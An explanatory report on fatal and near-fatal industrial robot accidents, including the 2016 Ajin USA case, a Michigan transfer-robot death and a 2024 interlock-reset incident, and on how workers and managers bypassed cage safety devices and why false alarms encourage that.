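In June 2016, a 20-year-old machine operator entered a robot cell at Ajin USA, a car parts manufacturer in Alabama, to deal with a sensor fault. A robot started up and crushed her against another machine, and she died the next day. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order*, an open gate kept the robots switched off, and everyone who entered was supposed to hang a personal lock on it so that nobody could close it. A security camera showed workers going in and out without locks for over an hour in front of supervisors, and two supervisors were in the cell with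 her. Light curtains covered some of the sensors that workers had to clean, but not the one she was trying to reach.

In a plea agreement, the company admitted that a wilful violation had caused the death and that the robot could not have started if people had followed the procedure. It also admitted that its managers had received written warnings about missing locks in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The judge upheld some of the contested citations and dismissed others.

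A technician in Michigan died in a similar way when a transfer robot pinned him against a rack. According to Michigan State University's *Case 318*, he had apparently entered through a gate that should have shut down the robots when it opened. He had not attached his lock. Coworkers found the gate closed with its key inserted and the cell in automatic mode. They could not move the robot with its hand-held controller and had to unbolt the rack from the floor to free him.

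In December 2024, sensors at the entrance to a robot enclosure stopped the robot when an 18-year-old went in to clean a sensor. A coworker then reset the machine without knowing he was inside, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an account on a safety consultant's website. The entrance sensors had detected him entering but did not detect that he was still inside. Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell also stays stopped until a person acknowledges the alarm, which protects people only if that person can see the whole cell.

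People sometimes disable safety devices on purpose. According to the trade publication Safety News Alert, an inspector alleged that managers at one plant had bypassed the devices that stopped the robots when someone opened the cage. Workers reportedly told the inspector that they had been shown how to bypass them. After a death at a lathe, an official quoted by the U.S. Department of Labor said that employers too often bypass safety features "to speed production".

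In these robot cases, the protection should have kept the robot still while someone was inside the guarded area, and none of the accounts lists a force threshold set too high as a cause. The cases also show a risk of false alarms that calculations of lost time leave out. A detector that often stops a robot for no good reason can bring people into the guarded area and give them a motive to bypass the detector. At Ajin, welding dust settled on the sensors that detect parts, and workers routinely went in to wipe them. In Michigan, the line stopped frequently, and each stop required a technician.

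None of this gives an accident rate. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists accidents with the keyword "robot" in its *Accident Search Results*. The list includes a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also one who died of natural causes. It gives a date, an industry code and a one-line description for each case, but not the number of robots in use or the hours they ran.
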